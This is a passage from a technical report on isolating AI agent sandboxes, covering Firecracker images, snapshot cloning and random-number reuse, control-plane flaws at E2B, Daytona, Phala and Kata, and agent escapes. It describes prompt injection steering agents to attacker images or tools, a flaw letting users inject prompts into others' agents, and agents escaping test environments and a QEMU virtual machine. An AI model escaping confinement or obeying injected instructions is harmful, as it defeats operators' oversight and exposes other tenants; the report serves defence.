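4. It gives Firecracker a guest kernel from a separate file.

A malicious package usually gets in while the customer is building the image, and it can then run in every sandbox made from that image. The microVM and the egress filter still confine it, but it can alter the agent's work or read any files the customer adds later.

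An attacker may also be able to influence which image a sandbox uses. Cloudflare (2026) announced in *Cloudflare Containers, rebuilt to scale agent sandboxes* that agents can now choose each sandbox's image as they run. Hidden instructions on a web page could therefore lead an agent to pick an attacker's image, unless the operator accepts only images on an approved list. The list should identify each image by its digest, a cryptographic hash of the contents. A name such as "latest" isn't enough, because whoever controls the registry account can point it at a different image.

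Outdated kernels enter at the fourth step. A customer who rebuilds an image every night gets new libraries but keeps the old kernel, because the operator supplies the kernel.

Secrets get into images by accident, for instance when a build step needs a password to download private code. Cerebrium's *Rethinking Container Image Distribution to eliminate cold starts* explains that deleting the password file in a later step only adds a layer with a marker that hides it, and that the original stays in the layer below. Anyone who can download the image can still read it. Unpacking the layers into one disk image may not help, because deleting a file normally frees its disk blocks without erasing them. Unless the builder wipes the free space, an attacker with root in the guest can read the password directly from the virtual disk.

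The last risk is a poisoned cache. To start sandboxes quickly, operators keep popular layers or disk blocks in caches that many customers share. If an attacker can change a cached block, every customer who uses it gets the attacker's version. The software that reads the cache should check each block against a hash from a source that an attacker with access to the cache can't change.

### When the host opens the image

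None of these problems directly gives an attacker control of the host, because the design already assumes that the guest is hostile. The host is at risk when its own software interprets the image, such as when it unpacks the layers or mounts the finished disk.

A tar archive can contain symbolic links. If a program running as root follows one that points outside the destination folder, it may overwrite the host's files. The two jailer flaws of 2026 were the same kind of mistake, and antiTree recalls being "burned" by such file operations several times, especially when extracting tar archives.

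Cloudflare had a case of this in cdnjs, its public library of JavaScript files. About half of the library's projects updated automatically from npm. An attacker could publish an archive to npm containing a symbolic link, and the cdnjs update software would follow the link and overwrite local files. Cloudflare blamed the software for letting an archive write outside its folder and for running with more privileges than it needed. The company found no evidence of abuse.

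When a host mounts a disk image, its kernel's file-system code parses the image's directory tables and other internal records, all of which an attacker may have written. A microVM normally avoids this because the host treats the virtual disk as plain data. An operator can unknowingly remove that protection by mounting a guest's disk on the host to add a configuration file before a task or copy out the results afterwards.

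It is safer to unpack images in a separate microVM that has no credentials and delete the microVM afterwards. The agent's results can leave the guest over vsock, in messages that the host checks.

### How Lambda shares blocks between customers

*On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda* (Brooker, Danilov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lambda runs container images of up to 10 GiB. Lambda can start 15,000 containers a second for one customer, so copying the whole image each time was impractical. It was also unnecessary, because earlier research had found that a container needs on average only 6.4% of its data at startup.

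AWS considered loading individual files on demand but decided that the extra file-system code would expose too much of the software that customers share. Lambda loads disk blocks instead, and only the guest kernel interprets the files in them.

When a customer creates a function, Lambda unpacks the image's layers into a single file system, using a fixed order and fixed timestamps so that the same files always produce the same blocks. It then cuts the file system into chunks of 512 KiB, or 20,480 chunks for a 10 GiB image. About 80% of new uploads contain no new chunks. Among the rest, the median upload has 2.5% new chunks, which for a 10 GiB image would be 512 chunks, or 256 MiB.

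Storing one copy of each chunk for everyone would be easy if the chunks weren't encrypted. But the same data encrypted with two customers' keys gives two different results. AWS solves this with convergent encryption, in which the key comes from the data itself:

- key = SHA-256 hash of the chunk, mixed with a value called a salt
- stored chunk = the chunk encrypted with that key
- name = a value calculated from the hash of the stored chunk

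If two customers build on the same version of Ubuntu and the salt is the same, their shared files produce the same keys, encrypted chunks and names, so AWS stores one copy. Each customer's image also has a manifest, which lists its chunks with their keys and hashes. AWS encrypts the keys in the manifest with a key unique to that customer. Only the servers that run the customer's functions can use that key, so a server can hold a cached chunk without being able to read it.

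The manifest also protects against a poisoned cache. A server checks every chunk it downloads against the manifest and rejects any altered ones. Guests can't change the cached copies either. When a guest writes to a page on its disk, a host program saves the change in separate encrypted storage and records that later reads of that page should come from there.

These checks begin only after Lambda has made the chunks, so they would not detect a malicious package in the customer's image or a compromise of the software that unpacks it. They also can't repair a damaged chunk, so one bad copy of a popular chunk could stop many customers' functions from starting. AWS limits this by changing the salt over time and between data centres, which produces separate copies of the same data.

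Sharing could also leak a little information. According to Brooker and colleagues, a read takes less than 0.1 milliseconds if the chunk is already on the server and about 2.75 milliseconds if it comes from the nearby shared cache. In principle, an attacker could put a guess at a chunk's contents in their own image and time the first read. A fast read would suggest that another function on the server had used the same chunk. As with merged memory pages, the guess must match the whole chunk, which is 512 KiB. AWS avoided a related leak by not compressing the chunks, because the size of compressed data can reveal something about its contents.

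### Cloudflare's leftover disk blocks

In September 2026, one storage setting exposed customers' data even though Firecracker and KVM worked correctly. Cloudflare (2026) announced in *How Cloudflare addressed a cross-tenant data exposure vulnerability in Containers* that researchers at the security company Accomplish had found a way to read data that earlier workloads had left on disk. The flaw also affected Cloudflare Sandboxes, a product that runs on Containers and that Cloudflare sells as a safe place for code written by AI agents.

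According to Antipov (2026), in *Cloudflare отдавала контейнерам чужие данные с диска. Причиной стала одна настройка*, each container ran in its own Firecracker virtual machine. Its virtual disk used thin provisioning, a Linux feature that assigns physical space only when the guest writes something. Firecracker's bounds checks did not help, because the attacker read only from their own disk, where the host had put another customer's data.

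The host assigned space in blocks of 64 KiB from a pool that all customers shared. When Cloudflare deleted a container, its blocks went back into the pool. Linux normally wipes a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare had turned wiping off with the `skip_block_zeroing` option. This saves time, because otherwise a first write of 4 KiB can make the host write 64 KiB. But when a guest wrote 4 KiB to an unused part of its disk, it received a whole block, and the other 60 KiB still held the previous owner's data. An ordinary program would not see that data, because a file system doesn't return space that no file has used, so the researchers read the disk directly.

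According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), the researchers found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts on Cloudflare's production service and, apparently in a separate count, on 20 of 22 physical machines across four continents. They say the data included browser profiles and credential files. Cloudflare's shorter list includes complete SQLite databases. The researchers' scripts returned only counts and file formats, so the tests are strong evidence that customers' files leaked but don't show how sensitive the contents were.

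Anyone with a paid account could have started container after container and collected whatever data they found. They could not choose the victim or read a running container's disk, and the researchers did not show any way to change another customer's data.

Cloudflare searched its disk activity records for the researchers' method and found only authorised tests. This is reasonable evidence that nobody misused the method during the period the records cover. But The Hacker News notes that Cloudflare did not say how long that period was or when it first used the setting, so earlier misuse remains possible.

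Accomplish's Oren Yomtov reported the flaw on 4 September, and by 7 September Cloudflare had turned wiping back on. This protected newly assigned blocks, but running containers and the cached image layers that new containers start from still had unwiped blocks. Cloudflare therefore replaced every running disk, cleared the caches and restarted the servers, finishing on 19 September. Customers didn't need to do anything.

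The researchers also say that the flaw affected Cloudflare's Browser Run service, which Cloudflare does not mention in its post. Their claim is plausible because Cloudflare has said that its hosted browsers run on its container platform.

Operators can test for this kind of leak by filling one sandbox's disk with a recognisable pattern, deleting the sandbox, then starting others on the same host and searching their raw disks for the pattern. They can also encrypt each microVM's disk on the host with a separate key and destroy that key when the microVM ends, which makes any leftover blocks unreadable.

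### What is in a snapshot?

A Firecracker snapshot consists of several files. Firecracker's documentation lists a guest memory file and a state file, which records the condition of the virtual hardware that KVM and Firecracker supply. The guest's disks are separate files, and the operator has to save copies of them that match the saved memory.

A snapshot contains far more than an image does. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a guide to its Lambda MicroVMs service, it includes running processes, background jobs, open files and network connections. When the microVM resumes, the processes continue from the moment of the snapshot, but the network connections may not survive.

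Whoever can write to the memory file controls the guest, because the file contains the guest kernel and every running program. The state file is more dangerous to the host. Firecracker uses it to rebuild the virtual devices and passes some of it to KVM, so a forged file might create settings that no guest could normally create. AWS also listed specific snapshot configurations among the conditions for running code on the host through CVE-2026-5747.

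The state file has a CRC-64 checksum, according to the source code of squib, a separate program that writes snapshots in Firecracker's format. A CRC detects accidental damage, but anyone who forges a file can calculate the correct CRC for it. Operators should therefore never load a snapshot that a customer has uploaded. They should sign snapshot files when they create them and check the signatures before loading them.

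A signature proves only who saved the snapshot. If an attacker had already taken over the Firecracker process, the operator might sign a malicious state file. A snapshot shared by many customers should come from a guest that has never run untrusted code. A snapshot of a paused agent session can't meet that standard, so the operator should resume it only for the same tenant and in a new jail.

### The process that supplies memory

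According to Firecracker's documentation, a resumed guest's memory is loaded from the snapshot's memory file only as the guest needs it, and Firecracker makes a private copy of a page when the guest writes to it. Many clones can therefore use one file. *FaaSnap*, a research system that *Aquifer* (2026) describes, opens the shared file as read-only for this reason. Each new snapshot needs a new file, because if an operator updated the existing one in place, a running guest could end up with a mixture of old and new memory.

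The host kernel can fetch the missing pages itself, or the operator can assign the job to a page-fault handler, a separate host process. Firecracker gives the handler access to the guest's memory through a local socket. When one of the guest's virtual processors touches a missing page, the host kernel pauses that processor and notifies the handler, which copies the page into place. The handler can fetch pages from another machine or decrypt them before copying them.

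The handler belongs in the trusted computing base because it determines the contents of the guest's memory. A faulty handler could give one tenant a page from another tenant's snapshot. If the handler stops working, the guest hangs the next time it accesses a missing page.

When the jailer is used, Firecracker's documentation requires the page-fault handler, its socket and the memory file to be inside the jail, and allows only Firecracker and the handler to access the socket. Because Firecracker has this access, an attacker who takes it over can send the handler malformed messages. It is best to run a separate unprivileged handler for each microVM and give it only that tenant's snapshot.

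The handler is also a good place to check for tampering. Hashing an entire 512 MiB memory file at 2 GB a second would take about a quarter of a second, while Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. The operator can instead store a hash for each small block and have the handler check blocks as it loads them, much as Lambda checks image chunks.

### Two clones, one token

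Computers usually produce random numbers with a generator that starts from an unpredictable value, the seed, and calculates everything else from it. A toy generator might multiply its current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16:

next = (5 × current + 3) mod 16

Suppose the current number is 7 when the operator takes a snapshot, and two clones later resume from it. The first clone calculates 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. Its next two numbers are 1 and 8. The second clone also produces 6, 1 and 8.

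A real generator has far more possible states, but two copies of the same state still produce the same output. If a web application in the snapshot uses its generator to create login tokens, the two clones can issue the same token to different people. If the clones share a user database, one person's token may then give access to the other's account.

An attacker who can start a sandbox from the same snapshot doesn't need to wait for such a coincidence. They can read the random number generator's state in their own clone and calculate what the other clones will produce.

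*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes other consequences. Duplicate identifiers can corrupt a database or make a service treat two different requests as one. Programs that wait a random time before retrying may all retry at once and overload a server.

Encryption can fail too. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, combines a key with a nonce, a number that a program must never use twice with the same key, to produce a stream of bits. It then combines the stream S with the message M using XOR, an operation that cancels out when applied twice. If two clones have the same key and use the same nonce, an eavesdropper can combine their encrypted messages:

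(M₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ S) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, combining the ciphertexts cancels out the keystream, and anyone who knows one message can work out the other without the key. The US standard for AES-GCM requires the chance of a repeated nonce to be at most 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. Two clones that start with the same key and nonce counter will almost certainly repeat a nonce.

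Clones of the same snapshot can also run one after another. *Random generator state cloning*, in the documentation of the encryption library Mbed TLS, covers these "serial clones". An operator creates one by resuming a paused session and, after it crashes, resuming the same snapshot again.

### What the generation identifier repairs

Firecracker's main remedy is the virtual machine generation identifier (VMGenID), a random 128-bit number in guest memory. Whenever Firecracker resumes a snapshot, it replaces the number and notifies the guest kernel, which uses the new one to reseed its random-number generator. Two clones of the same snapshot then get different random numbers from the kernel.

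Firecracker always supplies the identifier, but the guest kernel needs the right driver to use it. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, Linux has had one since version 5.18 on Intel and AMD machines. On Arm, the support Firecracker needs arrived in 6.10, so operators with older guest kernels have to add it themselves.

The guest's virtual processors start running before the kernel has handled the notification, so a program that asks for a random number in that short gap may get one from the old state. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy". The kernel normally mixes in values from the processor's own random-number instruction, which makes a repeat less likely, but Firecracker's documentation advises operators not to rely on this until the kernel has reseeded. Since Linux 6.8, the kernel has announced when reseeding is complete, so programs can wait for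 that.

Programs that have their own random number generators are a larger problem. Many libraries take one seed from the kernel and then calculate random numbers themselves, because this is faster. Reseeding the kernel's generator doesn't change their state. Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022), a summary of a developers' session, warned that these generators and existing identifiers remained identical after cloning, even though the kernel's problem had been solved.

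| Copied state | Who repairs it, and how |
|---|---|
| Kernel's generator | The guest kernel reseeds it from VMGenID |
| A program's own generator | The program must reseed after the resume |
| Tokens, keys and identifiers made before the snapshot | The program must discard them and make new ones |
| Random seed saved on disk | The operator must delete the file before the snapshot |
| Linux's boot identifier | The operator can place another file over it |
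| Network connections | The program must check them and reconnect |

Brooker and colleagues proposed two ways for programs to detect a resume. A program could mark some of its memory for the kernel to wipe when the virtual machine is suspended, then reseed its random number generator if it later found zeros there. Alternatively, the kernel could provide a counter that goes up after every resume. In their tests, checking a marked page before each random number had no measurable effect on the speed of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Getting a fresh 32-byte seed from the kernel took 11 microseconds.

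Brooker (2022) reports that AWS worked with the OpenSSL, Linux and Java developers to make common random number generators reseed after cloning. According to Firecracker's changelog, the VMClock device can notify ordinary programs when a snapshot loads.

AWS still leaves some of the work to its customers. Its guide tells them to create unique values only after a microVM starts. To replace older values, they can use a hook that AWS provides, which runs their code at that point. The cryptographic libraries in recent versions of Java, Node.js, Python and .NET are suitable because they get their randomness from the kernel. Programs that use OpenSSL need a version that AWS has patched for snapshots.

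Reseeding a random number generator does not change a value that a program created before the snapshot but uses afterwards. If a program has generated a token but not yet sent it when the snapshot is taken, both clones will send the same token. The operator has to stop activity before the snapshot and hold back new work after the resume until reseeding and the customer's hook have finished. Lambda can do this for requests because it controls when each one reaches the guest. An agent sandbox can do the same for commands, but background jobs in the snapshot may start running immediately after the resume. It is simplest to stop these jobs before taking the snapshot and restart them later.

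### Secrets in saved memory

A snapshot writes the VM's memory to disk, including any password that a program kept only in memory to avoid storing it on disk. It can also include data from freed memory, because programs usually release memory without erasing it. An access token used during the build may therefore still be in the memory file even if the program that used it ended before the snapshot was taken.

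The secret is then exposed both in the stored memory file and in every clone. Encrypting the file protects the secret from someone who gains access to the operator's storage. It doesn't protect against an attacker with root in a clone, because each clone receives the decrypted memory and the attacker can search all of it.

The only reliable approach for a snapshot that many customers will use is to build it without real credentials. The operator can supply them after the resume, or keep them outside the guest in a credential broker. A program can also erase its secrets before the snapshot and fetch them again after the resume. Brooker and colleagues proposed a feature that would do the erasing automatically for memory pages the program had marked.

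A paused agent session is harder to secure, because the customer wants to keep its memory. The snapshot may contain source code, the conversation with the model and any keys the agent has seen. The operator should encrypt the snapshot with a key for that tenant and give it an expiry date.

Some products avoid the problem by saving only files. A user in the Fly.io forum thread *How is sprite memory snapshotted and restored?* points to documentation showing that the company's Sprites lose their memory when they sleep. Cloudflare offers file-system snapshots as a public beta, and Vercel's snapshots also leave out running processes. Programs then have to restart after each pause, but they get new random seeds when they do. Any secrets they have written to files are still saved.

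### Old snapshots and old flaws

Resuming a snapshot restores the guest kernel that was running when the snapshot was taken. Installing a new kernel file on the disk does not replace the kernel already in memory. If an operator took the snapshot before fixing Copy Fail, every clone is vulnerable to Copy Fail, even if the operator has since updated the host.

An old kernel in a snapshot is less dangerous than an old browser, Git client or encryption library, since providers often give the agent root anyway. A hostile website or repository can exploit the old software to take over the guest while the agent is doing legitimate work, and then misuse whatever access the agent has. Restarting the program doesn't fix this, because the snapshot's disk also contains the old version.

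The guest kernel also chooses many of its protections against processor flaws when it boots, so a guest resumed from a snapshot may not use a protection that the host's new microcode has made available. This mainly endangers programs inside the guest, but several tasks may share that guest.

Operators should rebuild snapshots from a current image at regular intervals and refuse to resume any that are too old. They also need a record of the kernel, packages and Firecracker version in each snapshot, or they can't tell which ones a new flaw affects. Long-lived agent sessions are harder to update. The operator can save the customer's files and copy them into a new microVM started from a current image, but this ends the running programs.

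Updates to Firecracker can force the same work. According to the notes in squib's source code, a major change in the snapshot format makes older state files unusable. An operator with thousands of saved sessions may be tempted to keep an old version of Firecracker running to resume them, and that version may have known flaws.

### Deletion

Deleting a snapshot or image removes only the copy the operator knows about. Others may remain in caches, backups and later snapshots, and running clones have already loaded parts of the snapshot's memory. If an image contained a password, the customer should revoke it before looking for copies.

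Shared storage makes deletion slower, since a chunk that one customer no longer needs may be part of another's image. Lambda has no central list of which images use which chunks. Brooker and colleagues explain that AWS instead periodically starts a new storage area called a root. AWS copies everything customers still use from the old root to the new one, together with the manifests, and later deletes the whole old root.

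Before that deletion, AWS keeps the old root readable for a while. Any attempt to read it sets off an alarm and automatically stops further deletion, because the attempt suggests the copying missed something. This is a sensible defence against losing customers' data, but it means deleted data stays in storage longer.

Destroying a key can be much quicker than finding every copy of a snapshot. If a tenant's snapshots all use one key that exists nowhere else, destroying it makes even forgotten copies unreadable. This works less completely with convergent encryption. Destroying a customer's key makes the chunk keys in that customer's manifests unreadable, but the list of chunks stays readable. The keys for shared chunks also appear in other customers' manifests, and anyone who has the original data and the salt can recalculate them. This is harmless for a chunk of Ubuntu, but for a snapshot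 of an agent's memory, the operator should use an ordinary random key and accept storing duplicate data.

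## What can go wrong in the services that manage the sandboxes?

An attacker who takes over the control plane doesn't need to escape from a microVM, because the control plane can already create sandboxes, send commands to them and save their memory, and the hosts execute its requests. In 2026 an attacker exploited a missing check in the public API of the cloud company Phala and altered about 100 virtual machines in less than a day.

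### The parts of E2B's control plane

E2B publishes its control plane as open source, so outsiders can see how the parts fit together. According to E2B's architecture guide, customers send their requests to a public API, which handles all permissions and chooses a host for each new sandbox. Every host runs an orchestrator that starts Firecracker, maps memory and takes snapshots. E2B can run hundreds of hosts with hundreds of sandboxes on each. Inside every guest, a small helper program called envd runs commands and handles files.

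The orchestrator controls each Firecracker process through that process's local socket. In Browserbase's example, four HTTP calls are enough to start a microVM. None of them contains a password or token, so the socket's file permissions determine who can make them. If an attacker gets access, the jailer still limits which host files the calls can use. Kata hosts often run containerd, a program that manages containers, and its socket is far more powerful. containerd's threat model treats access to that socket as equivalent to root on the host.

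Commands, file transfers and terminal sessions take a different route. E2B's edge proxy finds the right host, and a second proxy in the orchestrator passes the connection to the sandbox. Such proxies often find the sandbox by an ID in the request. An architecture guide on Mintlify, for example, describes a proxy that uses these IDs to direct commands, terminal sessions and requests for build logs.

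Because a sandbox's ID is not secret, E2B's API also returns a token for envd when a customer creates a sandbox or connects to one. E2B's *Secured access* warns that without this protection, anyone with a sandbox's ID can control the sandbox. The protection became the default only in version 2.0.0 of E2B's programming libraries. If the customer turns off public access to web servers and other ports in the sandbox, E2B's proxy requires a separate token to reach them.

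E2B's guide doesn't list every service's credentials, but most of them follow from what the service does.

| Component | What it holds | What an attacker in control of it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public API and scheduler | Access to the user database; power to issue tokens and command orchestrators | Every tenant's sandboxes |
| Edge proxy | Routes to all sandboxes; tokens that pass through it | Every tenant's connections |
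| Orchestrator | Control of the host's Firecracker processes; access to stored snapshots | Every sandbox on the host, and perhaps other stored data |
| Firecracker's API socket | No credential of its own | One microVM |
| envd | The sandbox's token and environment variables | One sandbox |
| Log store | Programs' output, including any secrets they print | Many tenants' logs |

E2B's documents put the main security boundary between the guest and the host. Envd runs on the guest's side, so an agent with root can replace it or read its memory. The API is on the host's side and handles all permissions, so an orchestrator presumably carries out any request the API sends. If the API doesn't check who owns a sandbox, no later component is likely to catch the error.

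A helper like envd also needs protection from outsiders. OSV's *CVE-2026-86121* (2026) describes a flaw in Cua's computer-server, a program that lets an agent operate a virtual desktop. By default, the program accepted connections on every network interface. If a certain environment variable was missing, it also skipped authentication, so anyone who could reach its port could run commands. Version 0.3.42 fixed the flaw.

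### Acting on another tenant's sandbox

Phala rents out confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that the company's code had two functions for finding a machine by its ID, only one of which checked that the machine belonged to the user's workspace. Several API endpoints for changing a machine used the function without the check.

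One of these endpoints set a script that runs as root, with access to the decrypted secrets, before the customer's containers start. The attacker replaced this script on other customers' machines. Saving the change also restarted the machine, so the new script ran immediately. The processor's encryption worked as designed but didn't protect the secrets, because the machine decrypts them for its own start-up script. Phala's machines with blockchain-based key management were safe only because changes to them took a different path.

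The attacker went through lists of 170 and 165 IDs in two automated rounds, sending about three to five requests a minute to stay under simple rate limits. If each ID took one request, the two rounds together would have taken less than two hours. A customer reported the problem about 16 hours after the first unauthorised change, before Phala's monitoring had detected it. Phala fixed the endpoints an hour later.

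An AI coding assistant had helped write the endpoint and had chosen the simpler function. Phala's tests missed the mistake because the endpoint worked for a machine's owner. The company's test suite now checks every endpoint that acts on a particular machine and fails the build if the ownership check is missing. This is better than another manual review because a reviewer can overlook one endpoint among many.

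Daytona, which unlike Phala is an agent sandbox company, fixed several flaws of the same type in June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-54324* (2026) describes how any logged-in user could subscribe to another organisation's live notifications. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, these included events from sandboxes, snapshots, volumes and runners (Daytona's hosts), along with their data. The attacker needed only an account and the organisation's ID, which isn't secret. The flaw affected versions 0.101.0 to 0.184.0.

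Another Daytona flaw let attackers change data as well as read it. The API checked that the user owned the organisation named in the request, then looked up the role to change by its ID alone. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54322* (2026) explains that the API didn't check whether the role belonged to that organisation. Since anyone can create an organisation, anyone could pass the ownership check and then rewrite or delete another customer's roles.

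Daytona also let people accept an invitation with an email address they hadn't verified. OSV's *CVE-2026-54320* (2026) rates this 8.4 out of 10, because it could let an attacker take over another tenant's organisation.

In Suna, an agent platform, an attacker could control another user's agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66027* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could read other users' waiting prompts and add new ones. Suna then passed the added prompts to the victim's running agent, which acted on them with the victim's credentials. This has the effect of a prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't have to hide instructions on a web page and hope the agent reads them.

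Customers can also undo a provider's access control. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the sandbox provider Modal, said a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent behind the Hugging Face intrusion used this endpoint. Bubna said the agent had not compromised Modal's platform or isolation, which is consistent with the rest of the account because the endpoint was open to everyone.

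### Trusting what comes out of the guest

An orchestrator has to read data from the guest, such as command output, file names and reports that the sandbox is ready, and all of it may come from an attacker. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24834* (February 2026) described a flaw in Kata Containers that let a container's user become root in the surrounding virtual machine. Kata's developers believed that the host was safe, though they had some doubt about Arm machines running QEMU. But an attacker with root in the guest can control Kata's helper program and forge any message it sends.

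Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* argues that trusting a program in the guest moves the security boundary to where the host can't enforce it. Edera competes with Kata, but the argument is sound for any product whose threat model assumes the attacker controls the whole guest.

Kata had a more serious flaw in August. The host program that shared files with the guest ran as root, with its own sandbox and system-call filter turned off. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), an attacker with root in the guest could bypass the guest's driver and send requests straight to this program. For one type of request, the program didn't keep the path inside the shared directory, which let the attacker become root on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.2 out of 10 and lists version 3.31.0 as the fix. The flaw affected one configuration of Kata. Firecracker guests can't reach it because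 they have no shared host directory.

In Kata's case, the hostile path came through a virtual device. An orchestrator could make the same mistake with a helper's reply, for example by saving a finished file under whatever name the guest supplied. The host should choose the name itself and check replies as strictly as Tracekit Box does.

Host programs also receive settings from customers, who may be just as hostile. Kata's default configuration let customers add options to the file-sharing program's command line, so a customer could make it share the host's entire file system with the guest (GitLab, *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package*). GCVE (2026) published the record on 23 July. Two weeks later, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50540* (2026) described another setting that could let an attacker choose Kata's configuration file. If the attacker could also place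 a file on the host, Kata would run the attacker's program there as root. Version 4.0.0 fixed this.

Checking customer input in more than one service can keep a single mistake from exposing other tenants' data. NVD's *CVE-2026-54319 Detail* explains that Daytona's runner used the customer's volume reference to build a host path without restricting where that path could lead. On its own, this flaw could at worst have let a customer read and change other tenants' volumes. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50824* notes that no released version was exploitable, because the API checked each reference against the database before passing it on. Daytona still fixed the runner, which was sensible because a later change to the API might have removed the only protection.

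### How far a host's credentials reach

Hosts need credentials to fetch images and snapshots and to communicate with the rest of the control plane. Suppose a provider has 200 hosts with 300 sandboxes each and stores a snapshot of every sandbox. An attacker who takes over one host gets access to its 300 sandboxes. If the host's storage credential can read every snapshot, the attacker also gets the saved memory of the other 59,700.

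We can only infer how far a stolen orchestrator credential would reach in a real E2B installation, because that depends on how the operator sets up storage. Lambda limits the problem by using a separate key for each customer. E2B's self-hosting guide keeps several powerful secrets in Google's Secret Manager, including the database connection string, a Cloudflare token that can change the domain's DNS records, and a token for Nomad, which manages E2B's services across the cluster. The hosts that run sandboxes should not be able to read all of these. At Hugging Face, narrow permissions kept an agent with a stolen server credential from reading the cluster's secrets.

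Providers treat host credentials as a risk. After a kernel flaw, apparently Copy Fail, became public in April 2026, Daytona fixed all affected runners within 12 hours and replaced their credentials (Daytona, 2026). Daytona had seen no escape to a host and called the replacement a precaution. It was sensible because an attacker who copies a credential before the patch can keep using it afterwards.

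Sometimes the provider holds a powerful credential for the customer's own cloud account. E2B's *BYOC (Bring Your Own Cloud)* describes a service that runs sandboxes in a customer's cloud account. Snapshots, logs and sandbox traffic stay in the customer's network, and E2B receives only anonymised measurements. But E2B still manages the cluster, and on AWS it receives a role for managing the account's resources, so its control plane remains part of the trusted computing base. E2B requires a dedicated AWS account, which helps to keep the role away from the customer's other systems.

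### A sandbox that outlives its deletion

To delete a sandbox, the API has to update its records, the orchestrator has to end the Firecracker process, and the proxy has to stop sending traffic to the sandbox. The sandbox's tokens must also stop working. If a host loses its connection to the API just as the deletion order goes out, the API might mark the sandbox as deleted while the microVM keeps running. The microVM would still have network access and any credentials inside it, but the customer would no longer see it in their list of sandboxes. This is an inference from E2B's design, not a reported fault.

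A flaw in Daytona had a similar cause. Daytona's customers can publish a preview of a web application running in a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54321* (2026) reports that a preview could stay public for up to an hour after its owner had made it private, because the proxy kept using a cached copy of the old setting. The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) adds that terminals were never exposed and that the flaw gave no access to other tenants' sandboxes. In version 0.184.0, changing the setting clears the cached copy immediately.

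Some parts of a sandbox are designed to outlast it. According to E2B's documentation, snapshots persist after the original sandbox is gone, one sandbox can be the source of several new ones, and connecting to a paused sandbox resumes it. Suppose hidden instructions take over an agent and the customer deletes its sandbox. If someone later starts a new sandbox from a snapshot taken after the takeover, the attacker's processes will start running again.

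The most reliable remedy for a lost deletion order is a time limit that the host enforces itself. Each microVM gets a short lease, and the host shuts down the microVM unless the control plane renews the lease. E2B's sandboxes have a timeout, which can serve this purpose if the orchestrator applies it without waiting for the API. Operators should also regularly compare the Firecracker processes on each host with the API's records and investigate any extra ones. During an attack, it is best to revoke the sandbox's credentials before ending the process, because copies may already be elsewhere.

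### Should the agent run inside its sandbox?

Customers can run the whole agent program in the microVM, or run it elsewhere and send only its commands to the microVM. E2B supports both. Its documentation has guides for running Claude Code and Codex inside a sandbox, and for using sandboxes to execute commands from LangChain's Deep Agents.

Running the agent inside the virtual machine is simpler because it can use files and tools directly. But the agent needs a key for the model and often a token for the code repository, and an attacker who takes over the guest can steal both. Rapid7 describes such a risk in Cursor's Cloud Agent, where a web page open in the agent's browser could connect to an unauthenticated local endpoint, run code in the session and reach its source code, credentials and GitHub tokens. Cursor fixed this on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication. Anthropic suggests a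 credential broker for agents that run inside the virtual machine.

If the agent runs outside the sandbox, the secrets can stay with it. According to the *Security Model* for eve, an agent framework from Vercel, the application holds the environment variables and has unrestricted network access. The sandbox gets only a separate workspace and the network connections that the policy allows. Earendil Works's open-source virtual machine sandbox also keeps the network policy and real secrets on the host. In November 2026 Willison released three sandbox servers that let existing programs such as Claude Code and Codex work this way.

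| Secret | Agent inside | Agent outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | In the guest, unless a credential broker adds it | With the agent program |
| Repository token | In the guest, unless a broker adds it | With the agent program, if it fetches and pushes the code |
| Conversation with the model | In the guest | With the agent program |
| Sandbox provider's API key | With the service that started the sandbox | Often with the agent program |
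| Files the agent works on | In the guest | In the guest, with parts copied into the conversation |

An agent moved outside the sandbox still can't be trusted, because it reads output from the guest. Instructions hidden in that output can lead it to misuse any tool that runs outside the sandbox. The agent program's own interfaces also need protection. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* describes an agent program whose local API accepted unauthenticated requests from its own sandbox, including a request to remove the restrictions. If one agent service handles many customers, a flaw in it can expose all their keys.

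If an agent has valuable credentials, it is still better to run it outside the sandbox, as long as each tenant's agent has its own confined process. That process doesn't need the sandbox provider's API key, which can create and delete sandboxes. On E2B, a separate service can keep the API key and give the agent's process only the envd token, which is enough to run commands in one sandbox.

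## How well do microVMs hold against AI agents that search for flaws?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through the network, without attacking the virtual machine boundary. A month later, a security company reported that an agent had broken through that boundary.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's engineers told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape a virtual machine and read a particular file on the host. The engineer, who had early access to the model, ran the test on their usual sandbox, a QEMU guest running under KVM on a Debian 12 computer with an AMD Zen 3 processor.

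### Three rounds against QEMU

| Round | Software on the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debian 12 with a kernel that lacked the Januscape fix | Januscape | Host froze after about an hour |
| 2 | Newest Debian 12 kernel; Debian's own QEMU and libslirp | Two libslirp flaws, both already fixed at the source | Escape |
| 3 | Debian 12 kernel; newest QEMU and libslirp, built from source | Four flaws, three of them new | Escape after about 12 hours |

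The company counts three escapes, but in the first round the agent froze the host without taking it over. The agent had written its own exploit for Januscape, the KVM flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The engineer had no doubt that the agent could have made the exploit work. This is plausible, since Kim had already used Januscape for a full escape, but the agent did not do so in this round.

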